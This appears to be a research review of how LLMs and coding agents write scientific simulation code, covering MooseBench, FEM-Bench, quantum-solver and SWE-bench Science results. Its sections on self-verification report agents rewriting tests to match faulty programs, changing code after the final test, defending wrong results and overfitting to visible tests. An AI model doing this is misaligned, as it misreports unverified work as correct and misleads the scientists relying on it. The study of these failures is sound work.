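The MooseBench benchmark has 220 requests in ordinary engineering language, each with an expert input file as the reference. One of the simplest is for the steady concentration of a substance across a membrane. One of the hardest describes a chain of reactions in a tube, where A turns into B and B into C. Its reference file has ten terms and six boundary conditions.

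In the first experiment, three models wrote each file in a single call, with no feedback. In a second, the models first wrote the specification they took from the request, then wrote a file based on it.

| Model | Violation rate | Files with a violation, out of those that ran | Unresolved items only | Every check satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From the request alone* | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 59 of 145 | 27 | 59 |
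| GPT-5.4 | 59% | 66 of 112 | 13 | 33 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 60% | 55 of 91 | 6 | 30 |
| *With a written specification* | | | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 57% | 75 of 132 | 18 | 39 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 67% | 52 of 78 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 66% | 73 of 110 | 8 | 29 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 68% | 97 of 143 | 9 | 37 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 30% | 40 of 133 | 18 | 75 |

A file counted as running if MOOSE finished normally, began to solve before the first error, or went two seconds without an error. A similar share of the files that ran to the end in the first experiment, 39–56%, had a violation.

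The unresolved files make the true rates uncertain. If all of Claude Sonnet 4.6's unresolved files were wrong, its rate would be 59% instead of 41%.

Of the 180 runnable files with violations in the first experiment, 104 had a wrong coefficient and 83 a wrong boundary condition. Only 7 had nothing wrong except the size of the domain or the length of the simulation.

GPT-6 Sol wrote more runnable files than GPT-5.4 but had a higher violation rate. GPT-6.1 Terra had about half the violation rate of the other GPT models. The researchers turned reasoning off for all the GPT models, and every file was a first draft. A current agent that reasons at length and revises its work would probably make fewer of these mistakes, though the experiment doesn't show how many fewer.

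Some of the violations may also be reasonable choices. The comparison is literal, so a file that uses different units or mirrors the geometry fails. The membrane request doesn't give a thickness or a diffusivity, so the model has to make up both, and its values may differ from the expert's.

The expert files weren't always right either. Song and colleagues found 38 reaction terms with the wrong sign in 34 of them, and corrected the terms before computing the results. MOOSE treats a positive coefficient as consumption, so the wrong sign makes a substance grow when it should decay, or the reverse. An automatic comparison would not have found the errors, because the checker derives the reference specification from the expert file. People who know MOOSE had made a silent error in about 15% of their files, and other errors may remain.

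### Whether the violations change the answer

To find out whether the violations mattered, Song and colleagues solved the files for 98 of the requests, selected before any model wrote a file. They measured the relative error ‖u − u_ref‖/‖u_ref‖, where u is the LLM's solution at a fixed set of points and u_ref is the solution from the expert file. A field of zeros would give an error of 1, and the right field with its sign reversed would give 2.

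Of the 294 files, 120 finished with results that the researchers could compare. Of the 63 with a violation, 56 were off by more than 1%, compared with 6 of the 48 that satisfied every check. The median error was 1.93 in the first group and 0.00004 in the second.

So most of the violations that the researchers could test were serious. They relaxed one rule after seeing early results, so the checker ignores the starting guess in steady problems. Under the old rule, the count would have been 56 of 66, which leads to the same conclusion.

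One of the seven files flagged for small errors was a false alarm. The LLM had rewritten the stretching of an elastic bar as an equivalent diffusion problem. Another file set the diffusivity through a parameter that MOOSE ignores, a real mistake that had no effect because the solution was the same everywhere.

Two of the files that satisfied every check were off by about 100%. They stated the right problem, but their mesh points were 1 to 2 mm apart, too far apart to resolve the layer about 0.3 mm thick where the substance reacted. The expert files had even coarser meshes, so their solutions were unreliable too. The checker doesn't test the mesh or whether the solver has converged. Finding this kind of error takes a numerical test, such as refining the mesh until the result stops changing.

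### When the checker's report made the code worse

A checker that can name the wrong term seems ideal for a repair loop because it supplies the error message that a silent failure lacks. Song and colleagues tested this with seven models. Each model wrote a specification and an input file, then made three separate repairs to that original file, using one call for each. In the first, a self-check, the model was prompted to review the file against the request and its specification. In the second, it received MOOSE's runtime log, and in the third, the checker's report on how the file differed from the model's own specification.

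One report on a GPT-5.4 file listed a diffusion coefficient of 1 where the specification had 30, and a source term that should have depended on temperature but didn't. The report separately listed items that the checker couldn't verify, so that the model wouldn't mistake them for errors.

The researchers scored each repaired file against the expert reference, as the weighted share of checks that it satisfied:

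S = (total weight of satisfied checks) / (total weight of all checks).

A missing time derivative has a weight of 4, and a wrong coefficient has a weight of 0.7. Weighting all checks equally did not reverse any comparison between the report and the self-check.

The runtime log changed the average scores of the five GPT models by no more than 0.02 in either direction. The report led to higher scores than the self-check for GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model. For GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-6 Luna, it led to lower scores than both the self-check and the original file. For the other two models, the difference between the report and the self-check could be due to chance.

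In the seepage problem, correctly comparing the input file with the specification can introduce an error if the specification is wrong. Suppose the request gives a permeability of 10⁻¹² m² and a viscosity of 10⁻³ Pa·s. The model's file has the right conductivity, K/μ = 10⁻⁹, but in its specification the model left out the division by viscosity and wrote 10⁻¹². The report then lists a violation: expected 10⁻¹², found 10⁻⁹. If the model follows the report, it replaces the right value with the wrong one, and the file still runs.

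GPT-5.4 mini's file got worse after the report in 35 cases. In 28 of them, the model removed a difference that the report listed, which created a new violation of the expert reference. The same happened in 30 of the 54 cases where GPT-5.4's file got worse. With the self-check, which used the same specification, it happened in none of GPT-5.4 mini's cases and in two of GPT-5.4's.

The report failed here because its reference came from the model whose work it was meant to test. A script that assumes three dimensions passes a check using its own value of d for the same reason. Running the files would not have revealed the problem either. More of GPT-5.4's files ran after the report than after the self-check (143 against 138), although the average score was lower after the report.

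To confirm the cause, Song and colleagues corrected the specifications of the three affected models step by step and repeated the repairs from the same starting files. The table shows the average scores after the self-check and after the report.

| Specification errors corrected | GPT-5.4, self-check / report | GPT-5.4 mini, self-check / report | GPT-6 Luna, self-check / report |
|---|---|---|---|
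| None | 0.815 / 0.778 | 0.625 / 0.607 | 0.763 / 0.715 |
| One third | 0.818 / 0.818 | 0.641 / 0.666 | 0.772 / 0.751 |
| Two thirds | 0.817 / 0.843 | 0.658 / 0.699 | 0.777 / 0.776 |
| All that the checker could match | 0.826 / 0.864 | 0.664 / 0.711 | 0.780 / 0.792 |

The report improved relative to the self-check at every step and finished ahead for all three models. Both prompts contained the corrected specification, but the self-check improved by only 0.01 to 0.04. The models often failed to detect where their own files differed from that specification.

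With the full expert reference, the report also beat the self-check for all four models tested, by 0.018 to 0.038. These gains are modest and come from a single round of repair, with one sample per request. Further rounds might increase them, or might carry more of a wrong specification into the code.

A model's average accuracy at writing specifications didn't predict whether the report would help. GPT-5.4 wrote the most accurate specifications but was among the models that the report hurt most. The two Qwen3 models wrote the least accurate specifications, but almost any feedback helped them because many of their first files were too broken for the checker to read an equation from them.

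### Getting the specification right

In practice there is no expert file to compare against, so someone has to check the specification, which may be manageable. For the three models in the stepwise test, a specification had a median of two errors that the researchers could correct, and 21–26% had none. The specification is a list of terms, coefficients and boundary conditions, so an engineer who doesn't know MOOSE could read it much more easily than the input file.

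A small test by Li and colleagues suggests that a complete specification helps. They gave their agent ten problems with known exact solutions and spelled out the equations, source terms and boundary conditions in the prompt. Using Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small open model, the agent produced eight files that ran, and all eight gave accurate results. The other two failed with visible errors, although an LLM judge had approved all ten. No file failed silently, but ten textbook problems on a square are too few to show that a full specification prevents silent failures.

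Worked examples can supply part of what a request leaves out. Shi and Zhang tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 110 fluid flow problems for OpenFOAM, comparing the computed velocity and pressure with reference solutions. The model solved 80.9% without tutorials and 96.4% when it had to read the relevant tutorial first. This is much better than the results on MooseBench, but the problems were adapted from the same tutorials, so the agent often had a close match to copy. Copying also caused failures when the agent kept every setting from the tutorial and missed a boundary condition that the request implied.

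A user who is new to the subject may not be able to supply the specification or spot a mistake in it. The lead researcher in *False Summit and Silent Drift* was an electrical engineer with no training in fluid mechanics, who used GPT and Claude to build a MOOSE simulation of graphene growing from methane. To model how the gas carries methane, both assistants used the term ∇ · (uY), where u is the velocity and Y is the methane's share of the mass. The correct term, ∇ · (ρuY), includes the density ρ. The two are equivalent if the density is constant, but here the gas warmed by 970 K and its density fell about fourfold.

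The simulation converged and showed methane falling to about 27% of its inlet level, which looked just like the graphene-forming reaction using it up. Turning the reaction off exposes the mistake, because the methane should then be almost evenly spread.

In another version, the agent left out the factor that slows growth as the surface fills up. This omission and other mistakes in the reaction model made the graphene cover the surface about 200 times too fast. Over three revisions, the agent defended the wrong results with arguments about the relative speeds of reaction and transport.

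The researchers then added four statements about the physics to the prompts as instructions, including the correct transport term. The number of prompts needed for the last and hardest stage fell by 91% with GPT and 64% with Claude. This was a single project, and the GPT version changed partway through, so the percentages may not carry over to other work. Even with the instructions, both assistants produced simulations that converged but had the wrong physics.

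## Finite element code that passes the agent's own tests

In MooseBench, some of the wrong input files came from requests that left choices open. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, removed most of that uncertainty. Each of their 17 tasks specifies the equations, the numerical method and the format of the result, and the model must write the finite element code itself. Agents that could run and revise their code submitted 926 programs, and 249 were wrong even though the agents had run their own checks in every case.

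### The benchmark

The tasks extend *FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2025), which is a separate project from FEABench. The original 33 tasks came from a first graduate course, and the best model at the time, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 30 of them at least once in five attempts. The new tasks are harder and cover metals that deform permanently, rubber-like materials, bending plates, interfaces that pull apart and vibrating structures.

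For each task, the model receives the name and inputs of a Python function and a long description of what the function should compute. Some tasks come in several versions, which differ in how many helper functions the model gets and how many it must write. The researchers run the finished function on a fixed set of inputs and count it as correct only if every output matches their reference program's.

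Fifteen models first wrote each program five times, each time in a single response and without running any code. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, with 87.1% of its programs correct. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon both reached 82.4%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash came last with 32.9%. Difficulty varied widely between tasks. Fourteen of the models solved one of the mesh tasks in all five attempts, but only four of the 75 programs written for the shape functions of a triangular plate element were correct.

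### One success in three, or three out of three

Suppose a model gets a task right in three of its five attempts. *Pass@3*, the chance that at least one of three attempts picked from the five succeeds, is 100%, because only two attempts failed. *Pass³*, the chance that all three succeed, is 10%, because only one of the 10 ways to pick three attempts includes no failures.

In general, for c successes in five attempts,

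Pass@3 = 1 − C(5 − c, 3)/10 and Pass³ = C(c, 3)/10,

where C(n, 3) is the number of ways to choose three things from n, and is zero if n is less than three. Hamdi and colleagues average both figures over the 17 tasks.

A high Pass@3 is useful to a scientist who can tell which of three programs is right. Research often has no reference to check them against, and then Pass³ matters more because it measures how consistently the model succeeds.

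### What changed when models could run their code

Six of the models also ran as agents in two set-ups. SimpleAgent, which Hamdi and colleagues built for the study, lets a model only run Python code and submit its program. OpenHands, a widely used open-source framework, adds a file system, a command line and a web browser. The table gives percentages for a single pass, SimpleAgent and OpenHands, in that order.

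| Model | Pass@3 | Pass³ |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.6 / 96.5 / 91.2 | 65.9 / 77.1 / 78.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.1 / 85.3 / 88.2 | 52.4 / 64.1 / 72.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.6 / 80.6 / 76.5 | 38.8 / 38.2 / 37.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 81.8 / 85.3 / 72.9 | 42.9 / 57.1 / 30.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 71.2 / 78.2 / 71.2 | 42.9 / 41.2 / 42.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.4 / 80.0 / 67.6 | 14.1 / 53.5 / 27.1 |

With SimpleAgent, Claude Opus 5's Pass@3 rose from 90.6% to 96.5% and its Pass³ from 65.9% to 77.1%. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the weakest model in a single pass, gained the most. A crash counts as a failure in a single pass, so some of these gains probably came from fixing crashes.

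GPT-5.6 Luna became more likely to succeed at least once, but no more consistent. Across the 102 combinations of model and task, SimpleAgent raised the number of successes in 41 and lowered it in 12, while OpenHands raised it in 31 and lowered it in 18. With only five attempts each, some of these changes must be due to chance.

Other losses have a clear cause. Kimi K3 solved one interface task in all five single-pass runs, but with OpenHands it used up its token budget all five times without submitting anything. GPT-5.6 Luna also went from five successes to none on a vibration task with OpenHands, but it submitted a finished program every time, so running out of budget doesn't explain its losses.

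SimpleAgent accepts a program only if the model's latest run ended with exit code 0, which a process returns when it finishes without an error. It accepted 501 programs under this rule, and 146 of them (29%) were wrong.

### Writing tests is a different skill

Hamdi and colleagues also had the 15 models write tests for the same tasks. A test succeeds if the reference program passes it and a set of deliberately faulty programs all fail it.

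One task in the original FEM-Bench is to compute the stiffness matrix of a beam, which relates the forces on the beam's ends to their movements. One faulty program for this task swaps I_y and I_z, which describe how strongly the beam's cross-section resists bending in each direction. The swapped matrix is still symmetric, so a test for symmetry doesn't expose the fault. A test on a beam with a square cross-section doesn't expose it either, because I_y and I_z are then equal.

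One of the benchmark's own tests exposes the error. It fixes one end of the beam, pushes the other end sideways with a force F, and compares the movement with the exact value, FL³/(3EI_y), where L is the beam's length and E is the stiffness of its material. The test sets I_y to 0.04 and I_z to 0.06. The faulty program uses I_z in place of I_y, so it divides by 0.06 instead of 0.04 and calculates a movement that is a third too small.

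Models that wrote good code didn't necessarily write good tests. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the best code, but 49.9% of its tests succeeded, compared with 82.6% of GPT-6 Astra's. GPT-5.6 Luna got only 54.1% of its programs right but ranked third on tests, with 74.3%. Fable solved two versions of a plate-bending task in all ten attempts, yet none of its tests for them succeeded. On the tasks about rubber-like materials, however, all of Fable's tests succeeded and only about half of Astra's did.

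Mohammadzadeh and colleagues found a similar gap with earlier models. They point out that a programmer can often follow a known formula, whereas a tester has to work out which properties the result should have and find a small case that would reveal a particular mistake. Training data may also contain few tests that involve physics. In both studies the models wrote their tests without running them, so the scores don't directly measure how well an agent checks its own code.

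### Weak checks

In *self-verification*, an agent checks its own code before submitting it. To find weaknesses in this checking, Hamdi and colleagues had three LLMs read the records of all 249 wrong submissions. The LLMs sorted the weaknesses into six kinds, and a submission could have more than one. In 145 cases the three disagreed on at least one label, and a fourth LLM decided.

In 73.1% of the wrong submissions, the tests covered too little. GPT-5.6 Sol tested a program for vibrating solids only on a cube aligned with the coordinate axes. The program passed those tests but gave wrong results on a distorted mesh. In 70.3%, the agent relied on general properties that many wrong programs also have. On the same task, GLM-5.2 treated the symmetry of the stiffness matrix and the correct response to rigid motion as confirmation that its program was correct, but that program also failed on the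 distorted mesh. More than half of the wrong submissions had both weaknesses.

Tests that were too lenient were much rarer, at 4.4%. GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the displacement it was checking, so a program that always returned zero would have passed. In another 6.0%, the agent changed its program after the last test. Luna changed how one program updated the accumulated plastic strain, a running total of permanent deformation, and submitted the program without testing the change. The total came out negative, which is impossible.

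These shares describe only failed runs. Agents whose programs were correct may have tested them just as poorly, so the figures don't show how much each weakness contributed to the failures.

Evidence from ordinary software suggests that an agent passing its own tests can be very weak evidence that its code is correct. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents added features to a program in stages, and each stage was graded with hidden tests. On stages where some agents finished with a passing test of their own and others with a failing one, those with a passing test passed the hidden tests 52.9% of the time, compared with 47.9% for those with a failing test.

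### Tests that repeat the mistake or change to fit it

In 71 of the wrong submissions (28.5%), the tests shared an error or an unchecked assumption with the program. One of these submissions was for a task on isotropic hardening, in which a metal that has begun to deform permanently needs more and more stress to deform further. Kimi K3 gave a material parameter the wrong meaning in both the program and the tests' expected results. The program passed all of these tests but failed four of the benchmark's five checks.

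A made-up example shows how such an error gets through. A metal bar has a stiffness E of 200 GPa and starts to deform permanently at a stress of 200 MPa, which it reaches when it has stretched by 0.1%. Its hardening modulus H is 50 GPa. This is the rise in stress per unit of permanent strain. Beyond 0.1%, however, only part of the extra strain is permanent, so the stress rises more slowly against the total strain, at

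EH/(E + H) = 200 × 50/250 = 40 GPa.

When the bar has stretched by 0.2%, the stress is therefore 200 + 40 = 240 MPa. A model that takes H as the rise per unit of total strain gets 200 + 50 = 250 MPa. If it calculates its test's expected value the same way, that value will also be 250 MPa.

In 30 submissions (12.0%), the agent saw a discrepancy but changed the test or reinterpreted the result instead of correcting the program. On a related hardening task, Kimi K3 had the right expected stress in its test. When its program gave a different value, Kimi K3 replaced the expected stress with a calculation that matched the program. The revised tests passed, but the unchanged program failed three of the five benchmark checks.

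For the metal bar, the exit codes would be as follows:

| What the agent does | Program returns | Test expects | Exit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests the program against the right value | 250 | 240 | 1 |
| Then corrects the program | 240 | 240 | 0 |
| Or changes the test instead | 250 | 250 | 0 |
| Writes the test from the same misreading | 250 | 250 | 0 |

SimpleAgent's rule blocks a submission when the program returns 250 and the test expects 240. The agent can satisfy the rule by changing either number. If the program and the test both contain the misreading, the test passes and the rule allows the submission.

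OpenHands has no such rule, and the results suggest that the rule made little difference to these two problems. Tests shared the program's mistake in 27% of SimpleAgent's wrong submissions and 30% of OpenHands's. Altered tests or interpretations appeared in 12% and 13%, respectively. The rule also applies to the latest run, but the agent may submit a different program from the one it ran. SimpleAgent produced 14 of the 15 submissions with untested late changes.

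Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much faulty code affects the tests that a model writes afterwards. They had five models write short general-purpose programs and kept the programs that ran but gave wrong output. Tests that a model wrote in the same conversation as the faulty program exposed about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% when the model started a new conversation and saw only the task description.

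Neither writing more tests nor asking the model to reason step by step first closed the gap. The tests ran about the same share of the code either way. Adding the task description hardly helped once the faulty program was in the prompt, which suggests that the models took their expected values mainly from the code. Still, even tests written without the faulty program in the prompt missed three quarters of the faults, partly because the researchers had selected faults that were hard to expose.

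### Separate coder and tester agents

After seeing these failures, Hamdi and colleagues tried dividing the work between two agents. Both receive the task description, but they have separate conversations.

The coder writes the program and can run it up to three times before it has to hand over a version. The tester receives that version in compiled form, so it can run the program but can't read the source code. It writes tests from the task description and keeps them for later versions. The coder gets the tester's written comments and the names of the failed tests, but not the tests themselves. Only the tester can submit the program, and only when all its current tests pass.

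A misreading in the code is therefore less likely to spread to the tests, and the coder can't alter a test that its program fails or change the program after the last test. But the tester can still rewrite or delete its own tests. It may also misread the description in the same way as the coder, since different models often make the same mistakes, as they did with the hydrology scripts. Even if the tests are protected, a program can be fitted to them, as in the galaxy clustering code, where a tuned correction passed every test.

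The arrangement worked well in one run, where Claude Fable 5.1 had to write a program for a rubber-like material without any helper functions and GPT-6 Astra tested it. Fable had checked its first version against an exact solution for a uniformly stretched body, and the displacements agreed to about 10⁻¹¹. Astra tried other loads and meshes, and 7 of its 15 tests failed. Fable then used Astra's comments to correct the tangent, the matrix that the solver uses to improve its solution at each step, but four tests still failed.

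Astra then added a test that moved the whole boundary by the same amount. The body should have shifted without deforming, but a point inside it ended up in the wrong place. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative of a shape function. Shape functions interpolate the displacement between the corners of an element, and their derivatives should add up to zero at every point, so that a body that only shifts has no strain. Because one derivative was wrong, the program calculated a strain that wasn't there. The third version passed all 27 tests Astra had written by then, as well as the benchmark's own checks.

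With Astra as coder and Fable as tester, Pass@3 was 97.6% and Pass³ was 88.8%, the highest scores in the study. With the roles reversed, the scores were 91.8% and 84.7%. The first pairing did better even though Fable was the weaker test writer, but its lead was only four correct programs out of 85, which could be chance.

It isn't clear how much of this success came from having a separate tester. Hamdi and colleagues describe the experiment as exploratory, and neither Fable nor Astra worked alone in SimpleAgent, so their results can only be compared with a single pass, in which they couldn't run code at all. Astra went from 70 correct programs in a single pass to 79 with Fable as tester. Fable went from 74 to 75 with Astra as tester, and its Pass@3 fell slightly.

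The study also didn't equalise the amount of computation used. Each run had the same token limit, but a pair of agents may have used far more of it than a single agent. A fair test would give a single agent as much computation as a pair to check and revise its own work, which Hamdi and colleagues leave to future research.

The two pairings submitted 16 wrong programs in total, all approved by the tester. Fifteen came from two plate tasks, the shape functions that most models had failed and a plate-bending program that the coder had to write without helper functions. As pairs, Fable and Astra solved these two tasks in 5 of 20 attempts, the same as when they worked alone in a single pass. A separate tester probably can't help much when neither model knows the right formulas.

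### How much independence a tester needs

Because the coder and tester were always different models, the experiment can't show whether a fresh conversation would have been enough. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, tested this with three small software services, including ones for room booking and equipment loans. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote each service and tests for it. It then wrote new tests in a fresh conversation, first from the specification alone and then with access to the code.

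The researchers ran both sets of tests on 46 planted faults. The original tests exposed 85% of them on average, and the tests from the fresh conversation exposed 95%. The original tests often left out subtle requirements that the model had implemented correctly. Tests written by GPT-5.5, a model from another company, exposed only 85%. The comparison covers a single pair of models, though, so GPT-5.5 may simply be worse at writing tests.

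Sonnet's services were correct in every run, so the experiment shows that a fresh start improves the tests but does not show whether it also improves the code. The fresh conversation was also useful for catching conceptual errors. In 91% of runs, before seeing the code, the model raised at least one question that the specification left open, and a user could answer such questions before relying on the result.

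Having a separate agent write the tests doesn't help if the tests are poor. In *ExecCritic*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) had one agent write a test for a reported software bug and another repair the code without being able to change the test. The repairing agent, a fairly small Qwen model, fixed 61.2% of the bugs without a test. It fixed 57.3% with tests written by the same Qwen model and 65.3% with tests written by the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. Only 22% of the Qwen model's tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the correct repair. Many of the others would have led the repairing agent to aim for the wrong behaviour, much as a wrong specification did in the MOOSE experiments.

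## Quantum solvers: repair with and without a reference answer

When agents write their own tests, the expected values may be wrong. Baresi, Bianculli and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?*, avoided this problem by checking results against a trusted conventional solver. They had five LLMs write programs for small quantum problems, and a model tried again whenever its program's result differed from the solver's. On the two easiest kinds of problem, the success rate rose from under 30% on the first attempt to about 80% after five. On the two hardest, it stayed below 10% even after ten.

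### The lowest energy of two spins

One kind of problem asks for the lowest energy of a chain of spins, tiny magnets that each point up or down. Neighbouring spins tend to align, with strength J, while a magnetic field of strength h pulls them sideways. For two spins, the energy operator, or Hamiltonian, is

H = −J Z₁Z₂ − h(X₁ + X₂).

Z₁Z₂ is +1 if the spins point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite ways, and each X flips one spin. The state with the lowest energy mixes these two patterns. The first term of H gives them energies of −J and +J, and the field connects them with strength −2h, so the problem reduces to a small matrix:

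```
[ −J    −2h ]
[ −2h    J  ]
```

Its lowest eigenvalue is E = −√(J² + 4h²). With J = h = 1, E = −√5, or about −2.236.

A classical solver can write out the full matrix for a longer chain and find the lowest eigenvalue in the same way. Each extra spin doubles the number of rows, so this works only for small systems.

The LLMs had to use the variational quantum eigensolver, a method designed for quantum computers. The program prepares a trial state with adjustable settings, measures its energy and changes the settings to lower that energy. The minimum possible energy is −2.236, so apart from measurement noise, a correct program approaches this value from above and stops close to it, perhaps at −2.231. The comparison therefore needs a *numerical tolerance*, the largest difference that still counts as a match. With a tolerance of 0.01, −2.231 passes and −2.20 fails.

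The tolerance has to be tight enough to reject wrong physics without rejecting good programs. Slim, Hamieh and colleagues (2026) set the tolerance for *QuanBench+*, a separate test of quantum code, by experiment. For each task with random output, they ran the reference program 1,000 times and measured how far each run differed from the average. On their scale, 99.7% of the runs were within 0.048 of the average, so they accepted any difference below 0.05.

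### How much the feedback helped

Baresi and colleagues call their method Q-SAGE. It covers five families of problems, with four instances of each. Besides the spin chain, the LLMs had to:

- split a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them (MaxCut)
- find the energy of a hydrogen molecule
- follow a simplified model of charged particles and their field over time (the Schwinger model)
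- find the lowest energy of electrons that hop around a lattice and repel each other (the Fermi–Hubbard model)

After a failure, the model received its program's output or error message and a request to fix the code. In a second condition, it also received the expected value. Each model made ten runs per instance in each condition, with up to ten attempts per run. The table gives the share of runs that had succeeded by the first, fifth and tenth attempts, averaged over all models and both conditions.

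| Problem family | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxCut | 25.3% | 80.3% | 90.5% |
| Spin chain | 29.5% | 78.5% | 88% |
| Hydrogen molecule | 12.8% | 26.3% | 29% |
| Schwinger model | 0.5% | 5.5% | 9% |
| Fermi–Hubbard model | 0% | 0.5% | 2.8% |

GPT-5.2 did best. On the hydrogen molecule, it had only 43 failed attempts across 80 runs. A run that never succeeds uses up ten attempts, so at most four of those runs failed. The other four AI models together succeeded in at most 40 of their 320 runs. On the Fermi–Hubbard model, three of the five AI models never succeeded.

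Repair clearly improved correctness here, because the feedback identified wrong numbers as well as crashes. But the experiment compared repair only with a single attempt, so some of the gain may have come from having more tries.

Slim and colleagues also compared repair with fresh attempts. They gave 12 models 42 tasks in each of three quantum programming frameworks and allowed up to five repairs after a crash or wrong answer. With Qiskit, IBM's framework, GPT-5.1 solved 57.1% of the tasks at the first attempt and 83.3% with repair. When it made five fresh attempts at each task, at least one was correct for 76.2% of the tasks. Repair beat fresh attempts in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and framework, but it allowed up to six programs per task instead of five.

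Showing a model its failed code without any evidence of what went wrong can make it less likely to succeed than starting fresh. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, studied 290 cases in which a very small model had already failed a short exercise eight times. Fresh attempts solved 26 of them, while attempts that started from the failed code solved 8. When the model also saw facts from the failed tests, it solved 26.

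In Q-SAGE, some repair runs took orders of magnitude longer to succeed than a first attempt, especially on the harder problems. For GPT-5.2, the extra time was modest and not statistically significant.

### What the expected value adds

Showing the expected value did not significantly change success for any model or family. But with only four instances per family, the tests could have missed any effect that wasn't large.

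Baresi and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that developers without a reference can still get correct solutions within a few rounds, although they suggest that this may be possible. In both conditions, the classical solver decided whether the loop continued, so a request to fix a program that had run normally implied that its numerical result was wrong. A developer without a reference wouldn't know when to send that request or which of ten programs to keep. Physics-based checks, such as the conserved quantities and exact solutions that *FUSION* (2026) describes for nuclear physics codes, can partly make up for the missing reference.

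The result suggests that a reference answer doesn't help much in finding the mistake. If a program prints −2.828 and the model has the correct answer, −2.236, the model still has to identify that the program counted the link between the spins twice.

Showing models the expected value also creates a risk, because a program that just prints −2.236 would pass. The models can't have done this often in Q-SAGE, or they would have succeeded in most of the runs where they were shown the value, even on the hardest problems.

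A program can also match one number by accident. The table shows the energies that three mistakes would give in the two-spin problem.

| Program | J = 1, h = 1 | J = 1, h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | −2.236 | −1.414 |
| Counts the link twice | −2.828 | −2.236 |
| Swaps J and h | −2.236 | −2.062 |
| Has the wrong sign for J | −2.236 | −1.414 |

Swapping J and h makes no difference when both equal 1, so the comparison misses the error unless it is repeated with unequal values. The wrong sign makes the spins tend to point in opposite directions but leaves the lowest energy unchanged, so comparing energies misses it for any J and h. Finding it would require comparing another quantity, such as how often the spins point the same way.

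Software repair offers more evidence of fitting to tests. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests in a widely used benchmark and rejected about 20% of the repairs that had previously passed. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) reports that 14 of 22 repairs failed hidden tests after models refined them using tests they could see. Telling the models only whether they had passed or failed didn't solve the problem. For scientific code, *Physics Is All You Need?* (2026) recommends testing at parameter values other than those used to tune the program.

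### From crashes to wrong numbers

Baresi and colleagues sorted the failed attempts by cause and classed a failure as a numerical error if the program ran but missed the reference value. That category includes both conceptual errors, such as a wrong term in the Hamiltonian H, and sound programs that stopped too far from the minimum.

Each cell below gives the number of failed attempts, out of a possible 800, and the share that were numerical errors.

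| Problem family | DeepSeek V3.2 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Qwen3-Coder-480B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxCut | 359 (21%) | 152 (37%) | 272 (43%) | 274 (66%) | 42 (52%) |
| Spin chain | 231 (14%) | 388 (4%) | 370 (17%) | 72 (50%) | 45 (38%) |
| Hydrogen molecule | 793 (3%) | 670 (53%) | 791 (56%) | 712 (87%) | 43 (91%) |
| Schwinger model | 800 (<1%) | 784 (12%) | 786 (8%) | 742 (33%) | 670 (71%) |
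| Fermi–Hubbard model | 800 (0%) | 800 (<1%) | 800 (0%) | 792 (<1%) | 762 (<1%) |

Numerical errors were GPT-5.2's most common failure in four of the five families. On the Fermi–Hubbard model, about three quarters of its failures were programs exceeding the 50-minute time limit. The other models' failures came more often from code generation or misuse of libraries. On the spin chain, 82% of gpt-oss-120b's failures came from calling a library incorrectly. Baresi and colleagues conclude that errors shift from syntax and libraries to numerical accuracy as models become larger and more capable.

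The evidence on model size is weak. DeepSeek V3.2 is the largest of the four open models, but code generation was its main cause of failure in every family. It mostly failed because it added explanations to its code when the prompt asked for code alone, so its failures are a poor measure of how well it handles the physics.

Ran and colleagues saw a similar effect in their test of environmental science calculations. When they changed the prompt to ask for code only, a small Qwen model still had no runnable program after five repairs on 37 problems per run, up from 2. All 85 TypeErrors in those runs came from functions whose arguments lacked default values. The strongest models always produced a runnable program under either prompt.

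A rising share of numerical errors can also mean different things. On the hydrogen molecule, numerical errors made up a similar share of failures for GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Coder-480B, but GPT-5.2 made about 39 and Qwen3-Coder-480B about 621, because GPT-5.2 was right much more often. On the Schwinger model, GPT-5.2 made about 478 numerical errors and DeepSeek V3.2 about three, because DeepSeek V3.2's programs rarely ran far enough to print a number.

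Repair also shifts the mix of errors toward wrong answers, even with the same models. In the test by Slim and colleagues, it reduced failures from 977 to 665. Calls to missing methods or quantum gates fell from about 115 to 25, while wrong answers fell only from about 456 to 355. Some of those 355 may have started as crashes, as in the hydrology scripts. *LQCDMaster* (2026), which describes an agent for simulating quarks, reports that the agent fixed most routine errors automatically, but that only comparisons with experts' results revealed wrong signs and phases.

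Stronger models may also make different conceptual errors. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) found that stronger models were less likely to analyse the wrong data or variables, but still applied the wrong operation or got the relationships between variables wrong.

### Failures in existing scientific software

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-bench Science*, tested newer models on much larger programs. Eight agents worked on 119 repairs and extensions to scientific software, in fields from chemistry to astronomy. The agents could run public tests as they worked, but to complete a task they had to pass all of its hidden tests. Claude Opus 5, which did best, averaged 96.6% on the public tests but completed only 57 tasks. Xu and colleagues classed 58 of its 62 failures as scientific and 4 as runtime or evaluation failures, in which the attempt didn't run or finish as intended.

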